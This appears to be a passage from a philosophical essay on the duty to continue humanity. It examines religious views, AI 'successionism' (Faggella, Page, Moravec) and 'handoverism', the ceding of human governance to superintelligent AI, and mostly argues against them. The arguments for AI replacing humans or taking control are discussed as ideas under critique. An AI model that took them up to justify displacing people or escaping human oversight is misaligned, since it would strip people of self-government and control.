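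The scientist James Lovelock and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose language is often close to religious, hold that humanity's role is to bring forth an intelligence that will spread through the universe. Dorobantu (2021), in *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*, calls this the "midwife" proposal and compares it with similar Christian ideas, such as the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's description of humankind as "evolution becoming conscious of itself". He thinks the likeness is superficial. For Stăniloae, matter is to be transformed so that God and human beings can meet in love. Kurzweil and Lovelock want a universe full of intelligence but, in Dorobantu's view, cannot say what it would be for. He also worries that people who accepted their goal would come to value human lives only for what they contributed to it.

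Dorobantu's main theological argument is that God made humans in his image and then became one of them in Jesus, which implies that humans, despite their faults, are "in a way enough". Christians hope to rise above their present nature through union with God, which the Eastern churches call *theosis*, rather than by acquiring faster minds.

The argument that humans are enough is a good answer to anyone who says that we must build our superiors for the universe to fulfil its purpose, but it does much less to show that humanity must continue. Dorobantu quotes the theologian Christopher Fisher, who describes cosmic evolution as complete because it has produced beings who can know God. If the process was complete two thousand years ago, one can fairly ask what further generations add. A Christian can answer that every new person is someone else for God to love, but then the duty rests on the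 value of each new person rather than on the argument that humans are enough.

### Leaving the future to God

Some believers may think we need not take precautions against human extinction because God will not let it happen. After the flood, God promises Noah that the waters will never again destroy all life, and a Christian might add that Jesus's death would have been pointless if humanity perished soon afterwards.

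Riedener replies that Christians do not reason this way about road accidents. They may trust that whatever happens on the roads is part of God's plan, but they still check their brakes. He doubts that extinction is different. The promise to Noah concerns a flood, and the Bible contains more visions of a terrible end than of a long and glorious future. In Revelation, the nations gather for war shortly before the earth and the heavens vanish. If God's goodness is compatible with all the misery we already know about, it may be compatible with our destroying ourselves.

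The ethicist Dominic Roser has made the milder proposal that Christian faith allows people to give up some control. Riedener finds this unstable, because he can't see why God's existence would justify being slightly less careful. But the proposal may be more about temperament than precautions, since people can be just as careful and still worry less.

*Called to Share the Father’s Love for Humanity’s Future*, an article for a Catholic publication that its author also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats preventing extinction as cooperation with God. The author hopes the Christian imagination can help people feel connected to their descendants and so become more willing to accept sacrifices. Christians usually think about feeding the hungry in a similar way, as work they share in and do not leave to God alone.

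Belief in providence changes what the duty requires. Christians have traditionally expected God to end history at a time only he knows, so they cannot be obliged to make humanity last as long as physics allows, though they can be obliged not to end it themselves. The same belief makes robot successors less urgent as a safeguard against extinction, because a believer who had taken every reasonable precaution and failed would not think that everything of value had been lost.

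In a Talmudic story, the prophet Isaiah tells King Hezekiah that he is dying because he has had no children. Hezekiah explains that he foresaw they would turn out badly. Isaiah answers that God's secrets are none of Hezekiah's concern and that he should have done what he was commanded. The story isn't about machines, but someone who declined to have human children because a better kind of child was available would be reasoning much as Hezekiah did, and a rabbi could give them Isaiah's answer.

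## The campaign for AI as a "worthy successor"

Some technologists think that humans should choose AI as their successor, rather than leave the end of humanity to God as some believers do. They are successionists in the strong sense, because they hold that AI *should* take humanity's place, not just that it may. Shiller reached a similar conclusion by comparing amounts of welfare, but many of the campaign's arguments start from the history of the universe.

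### From Moravec to Faggella

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote an early and much-quoted version of the idea in *Mind Children* (1988). The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes his prediction of a "postbiological" world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He denies that this would be oblivion. Gregory Paul and Earl Cox made a similar prediction in *Beyond Humanity*, and added that only humanity's existence "as a biological life form" would end.

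Moravec describes AI as both humanity's children and its usurpers, but children usually inherit what their parents have finished with, while usurpers take it from owners who still want it. Much of the later dispute is about whether AI would be an heir or a usurper.

We know the views of Google co-founder Larry Page mainly from other people's reports. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal essay, the book *Life 3.0* describes him arguing passionately that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a Business Insider account of Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, where Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was pro-human.

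Page's charge of speciesism stretches Singer's idea. Singer asks us to give equal weight to similar interests, and a digital mind that nobody has built has no interests to weigh. Someone who declines to build it may be making a mistake, but is not discounting anyone's interests. The charge would have more force against people who enslaved conscious digital minds that already existed. Page reportedly grouped the two cases together when he said that things would almost certainly go well if we did not "stop or enslave" digital minds.

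Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, set a standard for what would count as a worthy successor. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes his definition of it as a posthuman mind so capable and morally valuable that you would "gladly prefer" that it, rather than people, run the government and decide the future of life. It would have to surpass all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and moral value. Faggella says that creating such a successor should be the great and ultimately the only moral aim of artificial general intelligence.

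He puts most weight on two traits. The successor must be conscious, and it must be able to go on developing new powers and new kinds of value, which he calls autopoiesis. An unconscious machine that covered the galaxy with factories would fail, however intelligent it was, because there would be no one to whom anything mattered. A conscious machine that settled into a single pleasure and never changed would also fail. In *AI After Us* (January 2026), he and the journalist Robert Wright discussed whether an AI's sentience matters and which kinds of succession to avoid.

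Several guests on Faggella's podcast series about worthy successors seem to want something milder. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's episode, *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, applies the term to a whole civilisation rather than a machine. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's episode is called *AGI That Evolves Our Values Without Replacing Them*. Singer was also a guest, on *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*.

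### The two symposia

In June 2025 Faggella held a symposium in San Francisco called "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind". He reported that AI founders and researchers from all the top Western laboratories came. One speaker, the writer Ginevra Davis, argued that AI should look for deeper values than the human ones we might try to build into it.

Sigal Samuel attended a second, invitation-only meeting at the New York Academy of Sciences that September and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). She saw people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape American AI policy. The organisers let her name only the keynote speakers. Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He called humanity a torch that carries this flame and asked whether we shouldn't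 let AI carry it if AI could take it much further. He contrasted such "cosmic questions" with tying our moral hopes forever to 23 chromosomes, and the audience applauded loudly.

Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the meeting that AI could simply be a tool that helps humans flourish. Faggella called him brave for entering a room where most people disagreed with him. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist proposed asking AI to work out how to merge humans with it and then letting it direct its own evolution. He expected only a select group of people to make the transition. A researcher from a large AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems have learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in them.

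Samuel concludes that successionism is not a fringe view, while the Wall Street Journal essay calls it a niche position with influential believers. Both descriptions could be true, and neither gives a reliable count of believers. The guest list is a poor measure of support, because the organiser chose the guests and, as Carson's presence shows, they need not agree with him. Torres also cites the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says he often meets AI workers who think it would be good to wipe people out, and some who avoid having a "bio baby" in case it attaches them to the biological world. If there are many such people, the campaign is already affecting whether people have children, though only in a small circle.

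### Musk's bootloader and Davis's purpose

A bootloader is a small program that prepares a computer to run its main program and then has no further role. In August 2014 Musk posted that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", which he thought increasingly probable. In April 2025 he repeated the prediction but did not repeat the hope. By October 2026 he was treating the role as a possible success for humanity, which might involve spreading superintelligence beyond the Earth, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026). He still warned of AI's dangers.

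In an interview with the magazine Tablet that December, which the Chinese site Huxiu published in translation as *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk predicted that machine intelligence could exceed biological intelligence millions of times over. He still sided with humans and said that a superintelligence should ideally protect us. He also recalled Page's insult and gave Page's attitude as a reason for founding OpenAI to counterbalance Google. But he described the meaning of life as expanding consciousness and exploring the universe. Conscious machines could do both without us, so his loyalty to humanity must have some other basis.

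In *The Silicon Man*, a March 2026 essay in Arena Magazine, Davis imagines aliens who reach our part of the galaxy in 10,000 years and find only a superintelligence at work on its own projects. She asks whether human life would have been meaningful, and thinks that building the superintelligence could have been its meaning, a conclusion Musk resists.

Davis takes the "meaning" of life to be its purpose, which is what it was made for and what it in fact contributes. A finch's curved beak is for cracking nuts, although nobody designed it. She recognises that a purpose alone is not enough. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined learning that aliens had bred us as food, and few people would accept that as the meaning of life. We also want a meaning to be cosmic in scale, relevant to our own lives, and good. Davis thinks superintelligence clearly has the scale. It is also relevant to our lives,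 since developers train AI on almost everything people have written, including their jokes and arguments online. Whether it would be good is uncertain, and she calls betting on it humanity's greatest act of trust.

The finch is a poor precedent. Finches have curved beaks because earlier birds with such beaks cracked more nuts and left more young. None of our ancestors left more children by building a superintelligence, so natural selection can't have made us for that. Davis could use the second half of her definition and say that superintelligence will be our largest effect on the universe. But a thing's largest effect need not be its purpose, since an asteroid's largest effect may be to wipe out the dinosaurs even though it had no such purpose.

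Her defence of the bet is a dilemma. If something really matters, its value is part of the universe, and silicon minds should be able to find it as well as carbon ones. If nothing matters, we lose nothing by building machines that destroy everything we love. Williams offers a third option, on which human life matters to us, and this is neither an illusion nor a fact that any intelligent being would have to accept. A superintelligence could overlook it without making any mistake, and we would still have lost a great deal.

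Even if value is part of the universe, a superintelligence could discover it without caring about it, just as a person can know that cruelty is wrong and still be cruel. It might also discover that humanity ought to continue, in which case letting it replace us would have been a mistake.

### Evolution, superiority and inevitability

Page and Moravec present AI as the next stage of a long process. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who started the effective accelerationism movement in 2022, goes further. According to Vox, he regards the movement as a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. He has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

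There may well be such a trend, but it doesn't follow that we should further it. The universe also tends towards disorder, and that gives us no reason to increase disorder. Nor will AI be a further round of natural selection, because particular people will decide to build it and could decide not to. The argument from evolution is less an interpretation of the duty to continue humanity than a replacement for it. Its aim is the growth of intelligence, for which humans are useful only until something more intelligent exists. If we accept that aim, humanity's end does not violate our duty, which is to increase intelligence.

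Faggella's torch is closer to the subject because it offers an account of what makes humanity worth continuing, which Frick left room for. But consciousness is a much weaker condition than any that the usual readings of the duty impose. A planet of mice would keep the flame alight, but few people would call that a continuation of humanity. If Faggella answers that a richer consciousness is better, he has to say what makes it richer, and his answer will probably resemble the "person" reading. The image also works only if the torch has no value apart from what it carries. Anyone who thinks humanity has final value denies this, so the image cannot be an argument against them.

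The company researcher's view that the human spirit would survive in AI sounds like the lineage reading, but it relied on text alone. Sumerian civilisation has not continued through the scholars who can read Sumerian today, even though some of them know its poems better than most Sumerians did. A machine would need more than our writings to belong to our history, such as a life among the people who are still making it.

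The claim that AIs could be our moral superiors can mean that their lives might matter more than ours, or that they might behave better than we do. The first meaning leads back to Shiller's case for replacement and the objections to it. Better behaviour alone would imply nothing about who should inherit the world, just as being a saint would not entitle your neighbour to your house. An AI good enough to deserve our place would presumably be willing to share the world with us, so its goodness is better evidence that coexistence would work than that we should leave.

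If being surpassed is a reason to make way, the worthy successor must also make way for a worthier one, and so on without an obvious end. Davis accepts something like this about humans, whom she calls an intermediary step, because we are not the kindest or happiest creatures there could be. But most people value their friends whether or not better friends are possible. Samuel writes in Vox that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us", which is close to Williams's answer.

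The appeal to inevitability is the least promising argument for wanting AI to succeed us. Our parents will inevitably die, but that neither makes their deaths good nor permits us to hasten them. If AI's succession were inevitable, we could not have a duty to prevent it, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. But campaigning for it makes sense only if people can still affect the outcome, in which case the duty still applies.

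The word also covers two very different predictions. *Homo sapiens* will almost certainly not last a billion years, but it is far from certain that machines must replace us this century. Some of the people making the second prediction are building the machines. Davis writes that "the die has been cast", but also that nobody can make sure a superintelligence turns out well for us, and a reader who believed the latter might reasonably try to stop its development.

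A conditional version of the argument is much stronger. If AI is going to take over no matter what we do, it would be better for it to be conscious and decent than unconscious and destructive. Anyone could agree with that, even someone who thinks the takeover would be a disaster. Faggella's criteria would be useful for judging which kinds of AI would be better successors. He has also called for slowing the race to build such systems until we have worked out what we want from them. But he calls the successor the main moral aim of the technology, while the conditional argument supports it only as a fallback if we can't prevent a takeover.

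### What Torres thinks the word hides

Torres calls these views pro-extinctionism and accuses their supporters of two verbal tricks. One is to define "humanity" as broadly as Bostrom does, so that our species could die out without any "human extinction". The other is to care only about what Torres calls final extinction, in which our species leaves no successors. Torres contrasts this with terminal extinction, which here means only that our species ends, though when discussing the survey of philosophers Torres used "terminal" only for an end without successors.

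Whether the broad definition is a trick depends on who uses it. A politician who heard that a research group opposed human extinction would probably assume it wanted human beings to survive, and would be misled if it did not. Moravec and Faggella may be wrong, but they are open about what they expect or want to happen to our species.

Torres's distinction between Going Extinct and Being Extinct is more useful here than the accusation. Successionists talk almost entirely about Being Extinct, promising that the world afterwards will contain minds, joy and discovery, so that nothing important will be missing. The researcher who was untroubled by our extinction "on the cosmic level" did not address the deaths of eight billion people. An excellent successor does not make a massacre any less wrong, just as a murderer cannot excuse himself by raising a child who is better than his victim was.

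In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (October 2026), Torres criticised journalists and the statistician Olle Häggström, who had written an essay on the subject, for using a term that Torres thinks covers too little. Many people in Silicon Valley reject AI succession but still hope that posthumans will take over from our species. They want these to be transformed versions of themselves, not machines that displace us. Torres's examples include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has argued that we must merge with machines to survive, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that uploads might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits. When an interviewer asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive, he hesitated, then said yes. He went on to describe a wish for radically altered bodies, though he doesn't want to be a computer program.

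A defender of the lineage reading will see a real difference between the two camps, since people who hope to transform themselves want somebody's life and memories to go on. Torres thinks uploading would not achieve this, because a program can be copied. If an upload of you were you, two copies would both be you, and if one were deleted, you would be alive and dead at once. Defenders of uploading can reply that a person might survive as one of the copies or stop being a single person after the copying, but they need some such account. If Torres is right, the camps differ less than they suppose, because the uploaders would also be leaving the world to new minds.

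Torres distinguishes wanting to create posthumans from wanting them to replace humans, and calls wanting only the former the coexistence view. Torres considers this view hopeless because posthumans would have no use for us and would want our resources. Our treatment of other animals supports the worry. But the argument assumes that powerful beings keep only what is useful to them, whereas people look after ageing parents and pay to protect rhinoceroses. The argument also makes it too easy to count someone as a pro-extinctionist. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never publicly say that our species should die out, and predicting that his hopes would lead to extinction does not show that he wants it.

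### Preferring one's own kind

The simplest reply to successionism is that we prefer our own kind. One opponent's forum post compares succession to sterilising one's family to make room for better people. The opponent grants that it would be hard to defend a definition of moral value that required biological humans, but the argument does not depend on one. The opponent loves their own relatives more than similar strangers, does not expect strangers to share that love, and wants their own descendants to exist. Most people have a similar preference, so they can cooperate to protect it.

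Appealing to our built-in wish for human descendants is a better reply to successionists than claiming that humans are the best possible beings, which they can easily refute. A commenter objected that we also have a built-in desire to hurt people who oppose us, and that we rightly struggle against it. So a preference isn't justified just because it is natural. But reflection tends to weaken the desire to hurt opponents, and it doesn't usually weaken the wish to have grandchildren. Successionists would need to show what is wrong with that wish. Calling it speciesist is not enough, because people can want descendants of their own without harming or discounting anyone else.

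A preference does not create a duty, however. The AI worker who avoids having a baby out of loyalty to machines lacks this preference, and the argument gives them no reason to acquire it. The argument gives the rest of us a good reason to resist the campaign, but it does not show that the campaigners are betraying anything.

The same opponent accepts very gradual change if each generation endorses the next, which descends from it, and illustrates the limit with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees whose descendants slowly became human would have nothing to complain of. But suppose they raised llamas for meat, and the llamas became wise and kind, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and took over the planet. The llamas might run it beautifully, but we would still think something had gone wrong for the chimpanzees, partly because nobody had asked them.

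### What consent would change

If everybody freely agreed to make way for AI and lived out their lives in comfort, Going Extinct would involve no killing or coercion. That would answer the gravest objection to succession. It might also answer the objection that people don't want humanity to be replaced, since those who agreed would presumably no longer mind.

As in the infertile world, agreement among the living could end a duty that rested only on their own attachments, but it could not cancel a debt to the dead. It also could not remove a reason based on humanity's final value, just as the owners of a cathedral can all agree to demolish it and still do something wrong.

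Faggella defines a worthy successor as one that you would *gladly* prefer, meaning what you would want if you understood how good the successor was. This appears to include consent, but the consent is hypothetical. A surgeon cannot operate on a patient who is awake and refusing just because the patient would agree if he knew more medicine. Hypothetical agreement matters mainly when people cannot be asked, and the eight billion people alive now can be. The biologist in New York, who expected only a select group to make the transition, did not explain what the others would be agreeing to.

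Actual consent would probably not lead to replacement. If all but one in ten thousand of the world's eight billion people chose to have no children and leave everything to AI, the 800,000 who refused would still be twenty times the highest of Torres's estimates for a self-sustaining population. Even if a fifth of each generation left for the machine world, the community would stay about the same size as long as couples had 2.5 children on average.

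To end humanity, the campaign would need near-perfect agreement that lasted for generations, or somebody would have to forcibly stop those who refused from having children or take their land. Using force in this way would be conquest, even if the conqueror were worthy. Without such agreement or force, even a campaign that persuaded almost everyone would leave some humans living alongside the AI, and their prospects would depend on how it treated them.

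## Humans who survive under AI rule

Suppose eight billion people go on living in comfort and bringing up children, while AI systems make the laws, direct investment, conduct diplomacy and decide what happens in the rest of the solar system. On the species reading, humans have met their duty because the species survives. They have also met it on the person reading, because they are self-aware and have lives of their own, and on the rational-agent reading, because they still act on moral reasons when they keep a promise or nurse a friend. The lineage reading is harder to apply, because their languages, families and quarrels all continue ours, but humans no longer decide the course of history.

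### The dispute in autumn 2026

In October 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published the essay "Against Against Handover". Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: ‘Handoverism’* that Alexander separates two views critics tend to confuse. Successionists want AI to rule the Earth even if it tramples on human interests. Handoverists think humans should keep putting their own interests first, but that giving control to aligned AI (AI with the goals we intended) may be the best way to serve them. Alexander finds handoverism plausible.

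He describes five versions of AI rule, whose names suggest very different amounts of power: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Political philosophers use "night-watchman state" for a government that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone, and an AI that did only this would take little from us. In the version called God, we would first satisfy ourselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

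An employee of a large AI company told Ruxandra Teslo (2026, *Handing over humanity*) that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed, and that it was much better than everybody dying. Teslo thinks this supposed utopia looks more like a dystopia. She objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in it, or at what point most of humanity would have consented to it. She estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside AI companies holds some version of the employee's view ("handoverism"), and that the share is higher among people in core roles at the companies. Her estimate is based on conversations, not a poll.

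On 25 November, Axios reported that executives at rival companies were resisting the idea, which it described as widespread at Anthropic, that people should let superintelligent AI make some of their decisions. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that we must never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to gain efficiency or security. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which efficiency would not justify either. But he distinguished governing people from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he wants to see automated much more. Altman had already called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea".

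Not everyone believed Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks on the subject. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's essays, and that other company leaders have been much more explicit. But Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds that the denial matches what Amodei has consistently said in public.

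Mowshowitz argues more broadly that the companies have no plan that would end differently. The only alternative he knows of that is less bad than handover is not building superintelligent AI. Boaz Barak of OpenAI has proposed using AI to monitor other AI so that people stay in charge, but Mowshowitz replies that this would require a cap on the speed of progress, and that Barak has no good way to set or enforce one.

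If he is right, much depends on whether we can still choose not to build it. Someone who must choose between a benevolent handover and extinction should choose the handover on any of the four readings. But if we could stop, the handover would need a defence on its merits. The employee who spoke to Teslo said that stopping was impossible, but she has also met people in the industry who want an outside force to stop them, so she may mean only that no company can stop alone.

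### The case for wiser rulers

One argument for AI rule is that it might better fulfill the duty to continue humanity. Suppose humans governing themselves run a 0.1% risk of extinction every year, through war or some disastrous technology. Their chance of lasting a thousand years is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If wiser AI rulers cut the yearly risk to 0.01%, the chance rises to about 90%. These figures are invented, but anyone who thinks that the survival of *Homo sapiens* is all that matters should accept whichever government makes it more likely, even if no human has any say in that government.

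In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), writing as a guest of the research organisation Forethought, argues more broadly that AI could surpass humans in virtue, because designers can aim at goodness and evolution never did. AI could also surpass humans in judgement, and in speed when events move too fast for parliaments. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most high-stakes decisions, but only to systems shown to be aligned, good at philosophy, coherent, far more intelligent than humans and willing to revise their values. The systems would also need a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company.

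On this view, human oversight would be inadequate because people would ignore advice they disliked. If wise AIs told us to take the suffering of wild animals seriously, most of us would probably carry on as before. Giving humans a veto would be like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

In chess, though, both players want to win. Political disagreements are partly about what to aim for, and a community that prefers a slower and poorer life has not made a mistake like a beginner's bad move. The comparison is stronger where our choices hurt others, because we are then deciding more than our own affairs. Bentham's Bulldog, for example, expects that nearly all future beings with feelings will be digital, and worries that humans would neglect or abuse them on an enormous scale.

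Alexander proposes AI rule because it may be best for humans, whereas Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to pursue whatever is objectively best, if anything is, and otherwise a compromise among reasonable values. An AI with those instructions might conclude, as Shiller did, that happier machines should have our resources. In Faggella's terms, Bentham's Bulldog prefers a "worthy successor" to an "eternal hominid kingdom". So even on the species reading, we would have handed AIs the decision whether to keep meeting the duty.

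Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise that reduces this danger. Humans would keep control of the solar system, and AIs would decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Most people care little about distant galaxies, so they would lose almost nothing they want. People would still govern the places where they live, so this would hardly count as a handover as far as a duty to continue humanity is concerned. But humans would depend on the AIs to respect the boundary. Bentham's Bulldog expects humans to keep making serious moral errors in the solar system and thinks the compromise is worthwhile anyway, but the AIs would have to keep thinking so too for as long as the arrangement lasted.

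### Whether self-government is part of what should continue

Most people in recorded history had no say in how their rulers governed, yet humanity continued. The Poles had no state of their own from 1795 to 1918, but they survived as a people and founded one afterwards. Self-government, like flourishing, is therefore at most part of what makes humanity worth continuing, and humanity can exist without it.

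The pharaohs were human, however. Their subjects could petition them, bribe their officials or overthrow them, and a usurper's children could end up on the throne. Humanity still governed itself, though badly, even when nearly everyone was excluded from power. Under Alexander's fifth version, no human would be in charge. If people had no realistic prospect of ever ruling themselves again, they also could not console themselves as the Poles did, by plotting uprisings and hoping for a state of their own.

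Humans who survived under AI rule would lose control, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain and then reliably attain them. People under a benevolent AI might get nearly everything they wanted, perhaps more reliably than we do, and still set none of the goals that shape their society. The paper also summarises the philosopher Adam Bales's distinction between three ways AI could disempower people. AI could actively exercise power over us (domination), undermine our ability to get what we want (incapacitation), or play the key role in determining humanity's future (disenfranchisement). A benevolent handover might disenfranchise people without incapacitating them, which is why it can seem like both a utopia and a defeat.

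*Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), by Jack Despain Zhou, who writes the newsletter Tracing Woodgrains, gives a small example of achieving a goal without doing the activity it normally requires. A friend of his asked Claude to optimise a speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, a game the friend had never run, and had a new world record after a couple of days of prompts. The record was real, but if everything people admire came about this way, they would have reason to wonder what the achievements had to do with them.

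Jonas's argument raises a similar worry. He wanted there to be people capable of responsibility, and took parents and statesmen as his two models of it. Under AI rule, parents would still be responsible for their children, so his imperative would still have some content. But nobody would be responsible for a city, a country or the survival of the species. No generation could itself carry out the duty to continue humanity, since only the AI could ensure that another generation followed. A parent can meet a duty to a child by appointing a good guardian, and perhaps a generation could do the same for its descendants. But those descendants would then be wards for life and would have no such duty of their own.

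Still, much of human history is not political. A Welsh poet's work would still be her own if an AI set tax rates, and many people would gladly give up elections to be rid of war. How much of the lineage would be lost depends on which decisions the AIs make and on whether they could take over more whenever they liked. Republican political philosophers such as Philip Pettit say that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. A night watchman AI that could not exceed its powers would leave people in charge of most of their common life. The AI that Alexander calls God might choose to leave them just as much control, but it could take that control away at any time.

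### Children, colonies and public services

Bentham's Bulldog points out that we already let future generations take over, knowing that they will disagree with us, and that nobody formally decides to let them. Today's values will not last anyway unless we lock them in, and we would not have wanted the ancient Egyptians to lock in theirs. This is a good reply to people who fear only that the future will look strange to us. But someone can want humans to go on shaping their own history without wanting values to stay the same. A language can change beyond recognition over a thousand years and still belong to its speakers, because they changed it by talking to one another.

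The comparison also ignores later generations. A woman who passes the family firm to her daughter expects the daughter to pass it on in turn. If she leaves it to a manager who never retires, her descendants may live very well on the dividends, but none of them will ever run the firm. The comparison Bentham's Bulldog makes with children, who may not vote, fails for the same reason. Adults exclude children only temporarily and bring them up to take part later.

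A handover could look more like ordinary succession. Bentham's Bulldog suggests giving digital minds political rights and letting them become the majority. If there were eight trillion of them and eight billion humans, humans would cast about 0.1% of the votes. No human would have lost the vote, and if the digital minds were conscious, denying them theirs would be hard to justify. Humans would be like a very small nation in a very large federation. Such nations usually ask for control of their own schools, courts and land, and the solar-system compromise would give humans that kind of autonomy.

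People under colonial rule rarely agreed that better administration would justify it, though its supporters often claimed that it improved laws, medicine and administration. Ghana's independence movement said it preferred self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity. Amodei takes almost the same position when he refuses to trade self-determination for efficiency or security.

The comparison with empire is unfair to handoverists in two ways. Colonial rulers took power by force and used it to enrich themselves, whereas Alexander imagines that people would give power to a ruler with good motives. And the colonisers' belief in their own superiority was false, while a superintelligence really would be more intelligent than us. But the objection to having someone else decide what your country is for seems to survive these differences, because it doesn't depend on the governor's ability.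 An adult can be right to refuse a guardian who would manage her life better than she does. A people that was abusing others could not rely on this objection, though, and an AI that only stopped us from mistreating animals or digital minds would be more like an international court than an empire.

Alexander compares the state to a service provider. We do not mind who runs the waterworks as long as the water is clean, so perhaps we should not mind who runs the government. This is right for much of what governments do. Few people would feel that they had lost their place in history if software scheduled the trains, renewed their passports and calculated their pensions. But even for these services, people want someone to hold to account. In the 2010s an automated scheme in Australia claimed false debts from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, and it ended because the recipients could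 go to court and voters could embarrass ministers. A wiser system would not have made that mistake, so this reason for human oversight weakens as AI improves.

But besides delivering services, states decide who owes what to whom, which acts are crimes and what is worth fighting a war over, and these decisions set the goals that the services serve. A customer who hires a builder sets the goals herself and can dismiss him if he wants to build something else. The comparison therefore supports the automation of tasks that Amodei welcomes, but not asking an AI to arrange the world as it sees fit, because the AI would then be setting the goals.

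In practice, it may be hard to delegate tasks to AI without also letting it govern. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. If ministers approve budgets they cannot follow because the system that drafted them has always been right, they have given up governing, even though nobody decided that they should. Mowshowitz quotes a post by roon, a writer at OpenAI, who says that organisations tend to end up giving more of themselves to AI whatever their original goal. So people who reject handover in principle but automate everything piece by piece might end up in the same place as people who favour it, with less thought about the terms.

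### Consenting for people not yet born

Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for the project of building AI to replace human workers, and that nobody would if given the chance. A worldwide referendum could in principle answer this objection for people alive today, but it would be harder to answer for people born a century later, who would be equally bound by the decision.

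Binding later generations is not wrong in itself. Parents who emigrate choose their children's country and language, and almost no one alive today consented to their country's constitution. Leaving power in human hands would also be a choice made for later generations, who might have to live with the wars that followed. But the emigrants' children can go back, and citizens can amend a constitution. Rousseau argued that even if a man could give away his own freedom, he could not give away his children's, because it belonged to them. On this view, the living may hand over their own power for as long as they live, but any longer transfer needs the agreement of later generations.

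Like the people who suffer from pollution in Shiller's argument, people born later might not have existed if we had chosen differently, but they could still have a complaint. A child born into slavery would probably not have existed if her parents had been free, but her enslavement still wrongs her.

A reversible handover would meet much of Rousseau's objection because later generations would share in the decision. It would be more like appointing a caretaker than making a sale. Thomas Jefferson proposed that every law and constitution expire after nineteen years so that each generation could decide for itself, and AI rule could have a similar limit. Bentham's Bulldog would like a legal procedure, something like a constitutional convention, for humans to take back control, at least if the handover comes early.

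But the procedure would have to work when people wanted to use it. Humans who had not governed for eighty years would have no experienced ministers, judges or generals, and might not trust themselves to manage without the AI. Suppose each generation has a one in ten chance of losing the ability to take back control, because people lack the skill or no longer remember why it mattered. The chance that the ability survives ten generations is then 0.9^10, or about 35%. People would have to practise governing even when they had no practical need to, perhaps by keeping whole cities or countries under human rule.

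Bentham's Bulldog doubts that leaving power with humans, who might later pass it to AI, is any safer than giving it to AI, which might later pass it to humans, since humans have also locked in terrible institutions for centuries. But humans who keep control can still hand it over later, and once they do, they may well be unable to take it back. This is a reason to wait, or to hand over control gradually, even for someone who expects to hand over most decisions eventually.

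### What AI safety leaders count as disempowerment

In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. Their comments show that they were not all estimating the same thing.

One writer would not call humans disempowered if what people want, on reflection, still did much to shape the future, "even if humans as they exist today aren't around". Another also did not count a future in which humans deliberately empower "a successor species that retains many of our values", even if AIs were in charge. A third put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, but added that disempowerment need not make the future bad. A fourth wondered how much control most people have over their time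 even now.

The figures depend heavily on the wording. Suppose a respondent gives extinction a 5% chance, a hostile or accidental loss of control 10%, and a deliberate transfer of power to successors who share many of our values 40%. The respondent's answer is 55% if the transfer counts as disempowerment and 15% if it doesn't. The respondents had all attended the same meeting, and one critic complained that the organisers had chosen people with a similar outlook, so the comments are weak evidence of how common each opinion is.

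The first two respondents want human values to continue, and they would accept other beings acting on them. On the species reading, a future without any humans would fail the duty, however strongly our preferences influenced it. On the person and rational-agent readings, it could fulfil the duty if the successors were the right kind of being. People who accept the lineage reading disagree, because values can pass on in more than one way. A daughter who keeps up her father's bookshop, questions his choices and changes the stock is continuing what he began. Trustees who run the shop according to his will also carry out his preferences, but the family no longer sells books.
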